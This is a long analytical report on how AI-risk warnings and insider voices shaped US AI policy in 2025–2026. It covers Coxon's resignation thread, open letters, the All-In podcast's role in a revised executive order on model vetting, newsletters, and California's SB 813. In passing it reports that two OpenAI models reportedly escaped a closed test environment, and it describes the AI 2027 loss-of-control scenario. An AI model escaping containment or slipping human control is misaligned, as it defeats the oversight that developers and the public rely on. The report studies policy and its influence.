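Coxon told an interviewer that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Hindustan Times reports that those people quickly amplified his statements. Anyone who knew he was about to resign would naturally have been watching his account at eight o'clock. An embargo would explain the early newspaper story. Sources often give a reporter a story in advance on condition that it appears at an agreed time, and companies routinely launch products this way.

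The network's help also can't explain the size of the response. Many of the same advocates had promoted warnings for years without a result on this scale. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* goes further, arguing that no manufactured campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is too strong, since a planned launch can start something that then spreads by itself.

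The financial links are better evidence of shared convictions than of shared instructions. amuseonx concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, and that the scholarship is consistent with either explanation. It also lists a grant to the AI Policy Institute but does not explain how the institute is connected to Wildeford's employer, the AI Policy Network. The communications firm does not seem to work for only one faction, since its clients have included Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction benefits the companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

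Anthropic's interest is also hard to determine. Coxon accused the company of acting irresponsibly and suggested a ban that would stop its main work, but the ban would also keep competitors from catching up. Some Republicans saw the warnings as a "money grab", in the words of Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno instead accused Amodei of alarmism before the company's planned sale of shares and called his comments "panic-inducing". Talk of extinction could advertise the product, but it could just as easily deter investors.

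The evidence supports some coordination, more than Coxon admitted on Fox News, but not the claim that Anthropic or a donor planned his resignation. The case differs from the influencer campaigns that Model Republic investigated in that Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo posted under their own names, their employers are public, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone paid them or Coxon for a post. Coxon's messages to *The Wall Street Journal* and the date the communications firm started work would settle most of the remaining questions.

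None of this settles his central claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, which several of them confirmed. Townhall, which is hostile to him, accepts that his connections don't necessarily disprove what he said. But those connections are a good reason to doubt that the attention was spontaneous and to ask who benefits from the remedies.

### Letters and resignations before 2026

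The pause letter of March 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, then the most capable model. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and none of those companies paused. Two months later, all three heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It named no specific measures, so signing it did not require anyone to change anything. The two documents illustrate how a vaguer demand attracts more signatures to an open letter but is also easier to ignore.

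Leike, who had led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future, more capable systems under control, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the sentence Lichtenberg quotes is about one company's priorities, while Coxon described what people at two companies fear will happen to everyone. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and knew first-hand how OpenAI treated safety work. He then joined Anthropic, so a sceptic could say that he was also helping a competitor, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

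### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Lichtenberg, they asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

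This demand is more modest than the 2023 call for a pause. The signatories asked the government, which could apply the same rule to every company, for the means to stop or slow down. They did not ask their employers to stop work, and they did not set a date by which anyone should slow down. An employee or founder who accepts the companies' prisoner's dilemma argument can sign this without contradiction. It would have been much harder to get the same people to sign a call for a ban.

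The letter is better evidence of opinion inside the laboratories than Coxon's thread because it has over a thousand names instead of a handful, and some of the signatories run the companies. Yet Lichtenberg found that none of the earlier warnings he listed, including this letter, drew a political response as immediate and bipartisan as Coxon's thread did. This weakens the view that the thread succeeded because insiders confirmed it, since senior insiders had already signed a public warning in July. Perhaps a request for policy tools attracts less attention than a colleague's estimate of the chance that everyone dies. A young man giving up his job also makes a better television story than a list of signatures.

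The letter may still have had more influence on what the companies proposed. Amodei's essay two months later had almost the same title and called for pacing through coordination and outside evaluators, which is closer to the letter than to Coxon's temporary ban. But his co-founders had signed the letter, so it could as easily have reflected the views of Anthropic's leaders as changed them.

### When to believe an insider

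Coxon worked among the people whose beliefs he described, so he was well placed to report what they said in private. His knowledge of Anthropic is more limited. Axios put his time there at four months, while critics who searched for traces of him online say less than two. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He feared that competition would lead companies to cut corners later. His access to the laboratory gives less support to that forecast than it would to a report of something he saw.

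The same holds for Hubinger's 10%. He is an expert on AI alignment, but there is no record of past extinctions to check such a number against. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his picture of how the laboratories think plausible. The article also argues that most insiders who predict catastrophe know little about the fields, such as biology, from which they expect it to come. Readers can therefore accept what Coxon reported about his colleagues and still think the colleagues are wrong.

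People who risk or give up something to issue a warning are more likely to be sincere. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. This makes it less likely that he was promoting the company for profit, although he still holds shares in OpenAI and has become famous. Hubinger kept his job, but he contradicted the reassuring tone of his employer's public statements. Someone who signs a letter alongside a company's founders risks much less. Sacrifice isn't evidence that a warning is accurate, though, because people have given up far more than shares for mistaken beliefs.

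Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected statements supporting Coxon from eight current and former laboratory researchers. People who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to join in, and might have worried about looking callous, so we can't infer from the replies what share of employees agree. Friends and former teammates who have read the same books also provide less confirmation than the same number of strangers would. An anonymous survey of everyone at a laboratory would be much better evidence.

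Confidentiality makes employees' warnings harder to judge. An employee who has seen an alarming test result usually can't publish it, because employment agreements protect the company's technical information. He can say that he is afraid but not show why, so outsiders can't tell whether he has evidence. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because, he says, he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss privately. Revealing no secrets was legally safer for him, but it left readers with nothing to check.

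Some agreements have restricted criticism as well as protecting secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms. The "right to warn" letter followed in June. Its 13 signatories, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, asked AI companies not to forbid criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

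Employers can discourage speech even without a contract that restricts it. A researcher who wants promotion, or whose unsold shares are most of his wealth, may choose milder words or keep quiet. Coxon claimed that senior people do this in the press. If he is right, public statements from laboratories understate how afraid their staff are. But in a community where many people expect catastrophe, an employee who thinks the danger is small may also find it easier to say nothing.

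## Podcasts and the White House

David Sacks, who advised Donald Trump on AI, could call the president directly, whereas Jacob Coxon needed a viral post to get politicians' attention. Sacks is one of four technology investors who host *All-In*, a podcast about business, technology and politics, and he kept appearing on it while he was an adviser. *All-In* is the podcast most likely to have influenced American AI policy, if any has. But its hosts would be rich and well connected without it, so it is hard to tell what the show itself contributed.

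### The hosts and their access

Sacks was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until March 2026, when he became co-chair of the president's science council. His co-hosts are Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Friedberg sits on the same council, alongside Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Brad Gerstner, who often stands in for an absent host, helped devise Trump Accounts, a government-backed investment scheme for children. Calacanis often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation, but he shares the others' belief that AI is revolutionary.

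Sacks held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco in June 2024, before Trump gave him a job. Trump appeared on *All-In* later that month. On the show, he praised Sacks's house and said Sacks had introduced him to leading people in technology, according to *What does Trump's AI czar want?*, an online discussion whose original outlet is not named.

In July 2025, the podcast co-hosted a Washington event called "Winning the AI Race" to mark the release of Trump's AI Action Plan, which Sacks had helped to produce. According to Fortune (2025), he and his co-hosts went through the plan on stage and interviewed guests including Vice President JD Vance and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Friedberg told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and accused the media of spreading a false narrative. The White House had already finished the plan, so the event could only publicise it.

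On 14 September 2026, Huang was on stage with Sacks at the *All-In* summit when he took a call from Trump and put him on speakerphone. Trump told a cheering crowd that "the robots will not be taking over". He had already announced his opinion hours earlier, when he declared that the only AI regulation the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times.

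### How a 90-day review became a 30-day review

A dispute over whether the government should examine new AI models before their release is the best test of the hosts' influence. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The company restricted access because criminals might use the model to attack power, water or banking systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was particularly worried about the banks, and White House officials negotiated with the industry over an executive order.

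*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described a leaked draft of the order. Under the draft, developers could ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model", which would depend on classified tests led by the National Security Agency. They could then give officials early access to the model, so the government and selected companies could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Participation would be voluntary, and the draft explicitly stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

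On 20 May, the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Sacks had reviewed the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that Sacks began to object that night and called Trump the next morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", in one official's words. He told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. He also feared that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to Trump around the same time, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

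The industry was divided over the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary vetting, although some industry officials wanted to cut the period of government access from 90 days to 14.

Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, then revived the plan. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the White House that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Trump approved a revised version after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it the next day without a public ceremony.

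The table compares the leaked draft with the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the signed order.

| Provision | Draft of May 2026 | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Period of government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
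| Who designates covered models | National Security Agency | National Security Agency |
| Commerce Department's part | Through its standards institute | Through the Commerce Secretary and the institute |

The 30-day period comes before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The shorter period could still matter. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a policy analyst who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had gone through a 90-day review, the testers would have had about six models to examine at once. With a 30-day review, they would have had about two, but only a third as long to examine each.

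Sacks's victory was smaller than some reports suggested. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited him with shortening the period and keeping the framework voluntary, and said he had pushed for the clause on licensing. But the framework was already voluntary in the leaked draft, which also contained that clause. Sacks may have secured both earlier, or defended them against officials who wanted a compulsory system, but his call on 21 May cannot have introduced them. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks had won on delay but lost overall. That is closer to the evidence, though cutting the period by two-thirds was a real concession.

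Anonymous officials supplied most of the details, and many were angry with Sacks. Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* noted their "barely disguised contempt" for him. They had a reason to blame an adviser instead of the president, and Sacks's allies had a reason to exaggerate his achievements. Several news organisations reported Sacks's call, so it seems well established, but nobody outside the conversation can say how much it changed Trump's mind.

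Cai and colleagues also reported that the White House delayed the signing partly because several chief executives could not attend. Their absence might explain the cancelled ceremony, but not why Trump then signed a different text without a ceremony.

### What the podcast contributed

*All-In* may have influenced policy by persuading officials or by raising the profile of people Trump then appointed. Or it may simply have broadcast the opinions of men who already had access to him.

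The show's arguments do not seem to have persuaded the officials preparing the order. The hosts had been making those arguments for a long time. In late May or early June 2025, they released the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, whose notes link to an article on the "AI existential risk industrial complex". "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk. On 1 May 2026, three weeks before the planned signing, Sacks said on another podcast that the government should let AI developers "cook", according to *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026). The officials could easily have learned his views, but they kept preparing the order. The plan changed after private conversations with the president.

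Podcasts' influence on Trump is harder to judge. When he cancelled the ceremony, he said the order might interfere with America's lead over China, which was also one of Sacks's arguments. But his administration had treated AI as a race since 2025, and a source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation", so he may have agreed with Sacks before the call. In Kelly and Feng's NPR discussion *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, Emily Feng suggested another influence, the roughly $1 trillion that companies were expected to invest in data centres that fiscal year. A president who cares about economic growth might oppose new rules even if no podcaster had urged him to.

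If access matters more than the show, people with access but no part in *All-In* should get similar results. Musk and Zuckerberg's calls in May fit this, but Sacks called too, so the calls don't show whether access or the show mattered more. A dispute later that summer is a better test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body to set standards for AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Many executives supported it. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk separately told Trump that they did not, partly because it might give too much power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to the body, which the *Journal* attributes to those three men, none of whom hosts *All-In*.

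The advertising explanation is more plausible for the years before 2026. An interview before a large audience gave Trump a reason to spend time with the hosts, and it let him hear Sacks talk about policy before he chose an adviser. But Sacks was also raising money for him. Andreessen and Zuckerberg got seats on the science council without being hosts, so wealth and a famous company seem to be enough to get one. Researchers could separate the show's effect from these advantages by comparing investors who donated similar amounts and had similar businesses, some with popular podcasts and some without, but there may be too few such people for a reliable answer.

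On this evidence, *All-In* mostly broadcast views that its hosts could already deliver in person. It may have helped Sacks become an adviser, but the May dispute could have happened without a podcast. Records could overturn this judgement. A memo that recommended a shorter review and cited an episode would suggest that the show persuaded officials. An email from the transition team proposing Sacks because of his performance on the show would suggest that it advertised him. If Trump had already complained about the 90 days when Sacks called, the call would also look less influential.

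The show may also have kept its political allies together. Investors who hear the same case every week know what their friends will say to officials, and a politician who comes on stage learns which lines the audience cheers. This kind of influence would rarely show up in an executive order, but it could still make people more reluctant to disagree. Basu reported a fear inside AI laboratories that warnings about catastrophe will come to seem anti-Trump.

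White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that the president hears differing views from experts in many fields, and argued that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Trump did hear differing views. Bessent and Wiles disagreed with Sacks and got an order signed, and officials regularly spoke to Sam Altman of OpenAI and to executives at Anthropic. In September, Trump had a private dinner with Dario Amodei and afterwards called him "fantastic", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. But he may not have given these views equal weight. The *Journal* reported that Trump's own aides had made little progress in convincing him that AI has significant downsides. The experts he heard also included investors and chief executives with billions of dollars at stake. Sacks had to sell some but not all of his firm's AI holdings when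 he joined the government.

### Podcasts that carried warnings

Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, hosts *War Room*, a daily political show popular with Trump's supporters. He distrusts the technology companies that *All-In* celebrates. Days before Trump was due to sign a voluntary order in May, Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory, Frazier and Rozenshtein reported. Trump cancelled the order that week, and the one he signed in June did not authorise compulsory licensing, so Bannon's audience was not enough to win his main demand. His campaign may have helped Wiles and Bessent argue that Trump's own voters wanted something done, but WIRED credits the aides and the AI companies with reviving the order.

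Senator Ted Cruz remembered the 10–20% estimate of the risk that Musk gave on Cruz's podcast in March 2025, and repeated it on *The View* after Coxon's thread. But a few months after the interview, Cruz led an attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. It failed when senators voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. Musk's estimate evidently did not persuade Cruz that states should be free to restrain AI companies. He may have thought the estimate too high, or believed that Chinese AI would be worse.

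Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in an episode called *Can We Stop the AI Apocalypse?*. Yudkowsky wants an international halt, which would need politicians, so a member of Congress was an unusually useful host for him. Activists still point to the episode years later. In the autumn of 2026, Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, listed it as a reference for a conversation with two Republican organisers, Brendan and Randan Steinhauser. A researcher would need to find the interview's arguments in something Crenshaw did afterwards, such as an amendment, a vote or a letter to a regulator, to credit it with an effect on policy.

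Podcasts can also reach politicians who never listen to them, through organisers they have persuaded. The Steinhausers' history fits this two-step flow. Randan Steinhauser told Shapira that she had not been following AI two years earlier, and that articles and podcasts about superintelligence and loss of control had alarmed her. Her husband now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for safeguards, and she leads its work with religious groups. Her account doesn't establish how much the podcasts influenced her, as opposed to the articles or her husband's new job.

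Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had a much larger potential audience on Joe Rogan's show. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. Rogan endorsed Trump in 2024, so an appearance on his show might influence the White House through Trump's voters or through an official who listens. An official who picked up the argument there might mention the episode or repeat a detail that first appeared in it. Detecting an effect on voters would require repeated interviews with the same listeners.

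### How the format selects arguments

A guest with two hours can explain an argument with many steps. This helps Yudkowsky, whose argument that AI would cause human extinction depends on several linked claims. It also helps Sacks, who can argue that a testing rule leads to delay, delay to Chinese success, and Chinese success to American decline. In both cases, a listener may remember the conclusion without noticing that it fails if one step is wrong.

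Podcast hosts decide what to question. In November 2025, while Sacks was still in office, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz interviewed him on the podcast of their firm, a16z. In its summary of the episode, *David Sacks* (2025), a16z promised to "expose the regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies, treating a disputed accusation as fact. The firm is also one of Leading the Future's main funders, so the interviewers had little reason to argue with their guest.

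Sympathetic hosts are common on the other side too. Shapira disagreed with the Steinhausers about tactics, telling them he was sceptical of gradual legislation and of protests against data centres, but all three agreed that AI might end in catastrophe. On *All-In*, the regular hosts differ sharply over Trump's record and much less over AI. Listeners to either show could hear a lively argument every week without hearing the main objection to the hosts' own view.

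Producers also need guests people want to hear. These include famous executives and people with an unusual story, such as an employee who gave up his shares or Republican organisers who oppose a Republican president's policy. An engineer who thinks the risk is about 1% and has no plans to resign is a less attractive guest. Podcasts probably make opinion among specialists look more divided between alarm and dismissal than it is. Researchers could test this by comparing the risk estimates of everyone who discusses AI on the most popular shows with those in anonymous surveys of AI researchers. They could also count how often hosts challenge a guest's factual claims.

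For *Audible Reckoning* (2023), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution searched transcripts of more than 36,000 episodes from 79 political podcasts for claims that fact-checkers had rated false or unsubstantiated. About 70% of the shows had carried at least one. Bannon's *War Room* had the highest share, with such claims in nearly a fifth of its episodes. The study was not about AI, where the method would miss much of what matters because fact-checkers can't rate a forecast such as that AI will kill everyone within ten years. They can check narrower claims, such as whether the May draft made testing compulsory.

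## Newsletters, essays and forums read by insiders

An official can paste a paragraph from an essay into a memo or a bill, which is harder to do with a two-hour podcast. This makes the influence of writing easier to study, because a researcher can compare an essay's wording and date with those of a government document. To study a phone call to the president, the researcher has only the memories of people who may have reasons to misreport it.

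Newsletters read by insiders can have tiny audiences. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher who joined the White House staff in April 2025, wrote in *Take Off* that his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, had grown to more than 7,500 readers. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be about three of every 100,000 adults in the country. If his essays had raised support for a policy among them by 10 percentage points, national support would have risen by about 0.0003 points. Any influence on policy had to come through the few readers who draft laws or advise politicians, or through a government job for Ball himself.

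### The vice president and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of losing control of AI, in April 2025. He then explained it in long interviews, including one with Douthat (2025), *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*, released as a *New York Times* podcast on 15 May.

Ross Douthat soon interviewed another guest, Vice President JD Vance, at the American embassy in Rome. Catholic World Report's *In new interview JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) covered the conversation on 21 May. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced what Vance said about AI in *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter. After listing some worries, including a world with no cybersecurity, Vance told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

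Vance named neither the author nor the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had discussed on the show within the previous week. Axios' *First look* (2026) later reported as fact that Vance had read it. The claim is fairly credible because Vance brought up the paper himself and admitted skipping the podcast, though politicians can exaggerate what they have read.

The documented steps end there, and any effect on Vance's views or on policy is supposition. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Mowshowitz was encouraged and thought Vance might accept a pause if China joined. Someone hoping for a pause could just as reasonably be disappointed, since Vance gave the standard objection to one.

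Vance's answer was more open than his speech in Paris that February, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But Douthat had asked about an emergency, and nobody seems to have asked Vance that before *AI 2027* appeared. His view of regulation hardly changed. In Paris he had suggested that companies asking for rules might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His "Trojan horse" remark in 2026 expressed the same suspicion. Platformer attributes the administration's new interest in safety that year to a powerful new model, which is a simpler explanation than the influence of *AI 2027*, published the year before.

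Mowshowitz also listed Ivanka Trump as a reader of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argued that senior politicians and their staff will read something about AI anyway, so a knowledgeable author may as well write it. This is a good reason to write an essay, but it isn't evidence of how often essays make a difference.

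In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published a sequel to *AI 2027* that recommends a policy. According to Axios, they want to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as a forecast. In Kingdon's terms, *AI 2027* described a problem, and the sequel added a proposal that a politician could adopt.

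### Dean Ball in the White House

Ball published 75 essays in 16 months before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He served there from mid-April to 11 August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. In a Lawfare interview, he said he had been told that much of the job would be leading the drafting of the AI Action Plan. Statecraft, an interview series on how government works, called him the plan's "organizing author". He left once the plan was published, partly because he thought carrying it out required different skills. He then returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and announced in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that the newsletter would resume.

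A newsletter writer led the drafting of federal AI policy. It is less clear whether the newsletter got him the job, because he also held fellowships at two policy institutes, whose staff could have recommended him. The newsletter probably helped, since a future employer could read more than a year of his weekly opinions, which is a better sample of his judgement than an interview.

Particular ideas from his essays are harder to trace into the plan. In *On Private Governance*, a Hyperdimensional essay written before he joined the government, Ball said the government urgently needed to strengthen cyberdefence and ensure enough data centres, chip factories and energy. The plan covers all these subjects, but so did many Republicans and technology companies, and Sacks also helped to produce the plan. Much better evidence would be a rare phrase or unusual measure that appears in both the plan and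 an essay from before April 2025, but not in other people's proposals. Ball's most distinctive idea from that spring, private certification of AI developers, is easier to trace because it was taken up in California.

### From private certifiers to California's SB 813

On 20 March 2025, Ball proposed in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* that a state should license private bodies to set safety and security standards for AI. A developer that volunteered for certification and a yearly audit would be protected from all tort liability in that state, so people harmed by its AI could not sue it for compensation. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

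Ball thought juries were poorly equipped to settle technical questions that experts disagree on. He also worried that lawsuits could make companies secretive. A developer might discover an unlikely but disastrous danger that would be expensive to fix. If it keeps quiet, it can later tell a court that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

The obvious weakness is that developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answered that the state could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. This gives a company a reason to avoid a lax certifier, but only if the company expects the state to notice the negligence.

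Ball acknowledged that the idea was not new and credited earlier work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. A later version of that work, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), argues that legislatures struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements quickly, and that leaving standards to industry takes value judgements away from accountable public officials.

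Ball wrote in his essay that asking today's policymakers to design rules for advanced AI is like asking the ancient Greeks to write a Beethoven piano sonata. Six days later, the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813. His press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Ball making the comparison in almost identical words and then praising the bill.

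Ball's words therefore went from a newsletter into an official document. But this does not show that McNerney got the idea from the newsletter, and six days is very little time to read an essay and have a bill drafted. Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored the bill and employed Ball as a consultant. He disclosed this at the top of the essay, and said he had not drafted or reviewed any bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) credits him with helping to come up with the idea. Fathom's own account, Freedman's *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, starts with its research into how the United States governed earlier new technologies.

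The bill changed a great deal before it became law. The table's description of the first version comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), and its description of the final version comes from the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | Ball's essay | Bill of March 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves certifiers | Attorney general or a commission | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
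| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Legal benefit to developers | Protection from all tort liability | A defence against claims for injury or property damage | None guaranteed, but a court may consider an audit |
| Exceptions | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Intentional misconduct | Not needed |

The Judiciary Committee's analysts objected to the legal protection because companies that cannot be sued have less reason to be careful. They also noted that certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry, and that Fathom hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually take opposite sides on liability law, both opposed the bill. The committee still approved it 10–0. By January 2026 the bill included a new state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813*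 (2026), but the final law does not.

Under the law, the agency has until 2028 to publish criteria for the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Ball had written that his proposal depended on how much developers would value the protection from lawsuits offered in exchange. The legislature kept the certifiers but dropped that protection.

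In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney credited Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel, saying that the law put into effect one of its main recommendations. The panel had published its report the week before he introduced the bill. McNerney had good reason to flatter the governor who had just signed his bill, but the panel did recommend outside assessments, and Ball's essay pointed out the overlap. The panel, Fathom, and Hadfield and Clark all favoured something similar, so the essay may have contributed little beyond a good quotation.

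Coxon's resignation thread might have affected Newsom's decision to sign the law, but not the law's contents. Senators gave the bill final approval on 30 August 2026, by 37 votes to 0, and it reached Newsom at 4 pm on 8 September, about an hour before Coxon posted the thread. Newsom signed it the next day, and McNerney said people had learned "just this week" that AI threatened humanity.

Ball predicted that other states would copy a scheme that seemed to work. In April 2026, Virginia ordered a study of the same idea after votes of 84–14 and 40–0 (Fathom, 2026). But California's law did not exist yet, and Fathom was promoting the idea in several states, so Virginia's law is better evidence of persistent lobbying than of one legislature learning from another.

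### Amodei's essays and his rivals

Dario Amodei has published several essays, even though he can reach powerful people, including the president, privately. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considered the remedies in Amodei's January essay more valuable than its warnings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in only four years, AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

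"We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with it in public. To escape their prisoner's dilemma, each company needs to know what the others intend. An open essay by one chief executive, followed by public replies, gives everyone that information at once, which a private conversation can't do as well.

The essay's publication and the replies to it are documented, but any claim that it changed what a laboratory will do is supposition. Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded standards body that summer, so he needed little persuading. Musk had told Trump that he opposed that body, which makes his agreement with Amodei harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the July letter on pacing, and Coxon's thread had appeared four days before the essay. If Amodei's position and his skill as a writer had been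 enough, the January essay should have had a similar effect.

A chief executive can sincerely endorse pacing and still speed up when a competitor does, which is why Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators matters. Evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises, provided they can examine models before release and publish what they find. Their access agreements and reports would be much better evidence of a company's commitment than a post on X.

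### What the regular newsletters do

Most newsletters influence policy less visibly, if at all, by shaping what busy people hear about. Clark's *Import AI* helps officials who will never read the research papers it summarises. Mowshowitz writes long weekly round-ups. In *AI #117*, he covered household robots, OpenAI's restructuring and Vance's interview, and quoted arguments from X at length before giving his own opinion. Readers can therefore follow disputes on X without opening it, an example of the two-step flow among specialists. Mowshowitz said he writes some pieces for a particular set of people, and occasionally for one person.

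*Transformer* does original reporting, such as its investigation of Build American AI's list of supporters. Gary Marcus, a sceptic, regularly disputes claims that current methods will soon lead to human-level AI. In 2025, two other sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued for treating AI as a "normal technology", which changes society over decades as people and institutions adapt. They published this in the same month as *AI 2027*, which made an almost opposite forecast.

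Newsletters can't be ranked fairly by audience because writers choose whether to disclose their subscriber counts. Ball's figure of 7,500 is from April 2025 and is probably out of date. Even a current count would not show how many subscribers read each issue or whether any work for a senator.

### Repetition and agreement

The people who write and read these newsletters often know one another, so an idea can seem to have more independent support than it has. The press release for SB 813, for example, quotes three supporters who all had ties to the bill or to its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom. Hadfield, a professor, had helped to invent the underlying idea; Ball, a research fellow, was a consultant to Fathom; and Andrew Freedman had co-founded Fathom. The release gives Ball's affiliation as George Mason University and does not mention his work for Fathom.

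The ties extend to the people who cover the subject. Statecraft's interviewer told readers that he and Ball had played on the same Washington trivia team. Platformer's column on the administration disclosed that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic. The writers deserve credit for disclosing these ties, and friends can criticize each other honestly. But if five newsletters recommend an essay because their authors all read the same forum, an official should treat this as closer to one recommendation than five.

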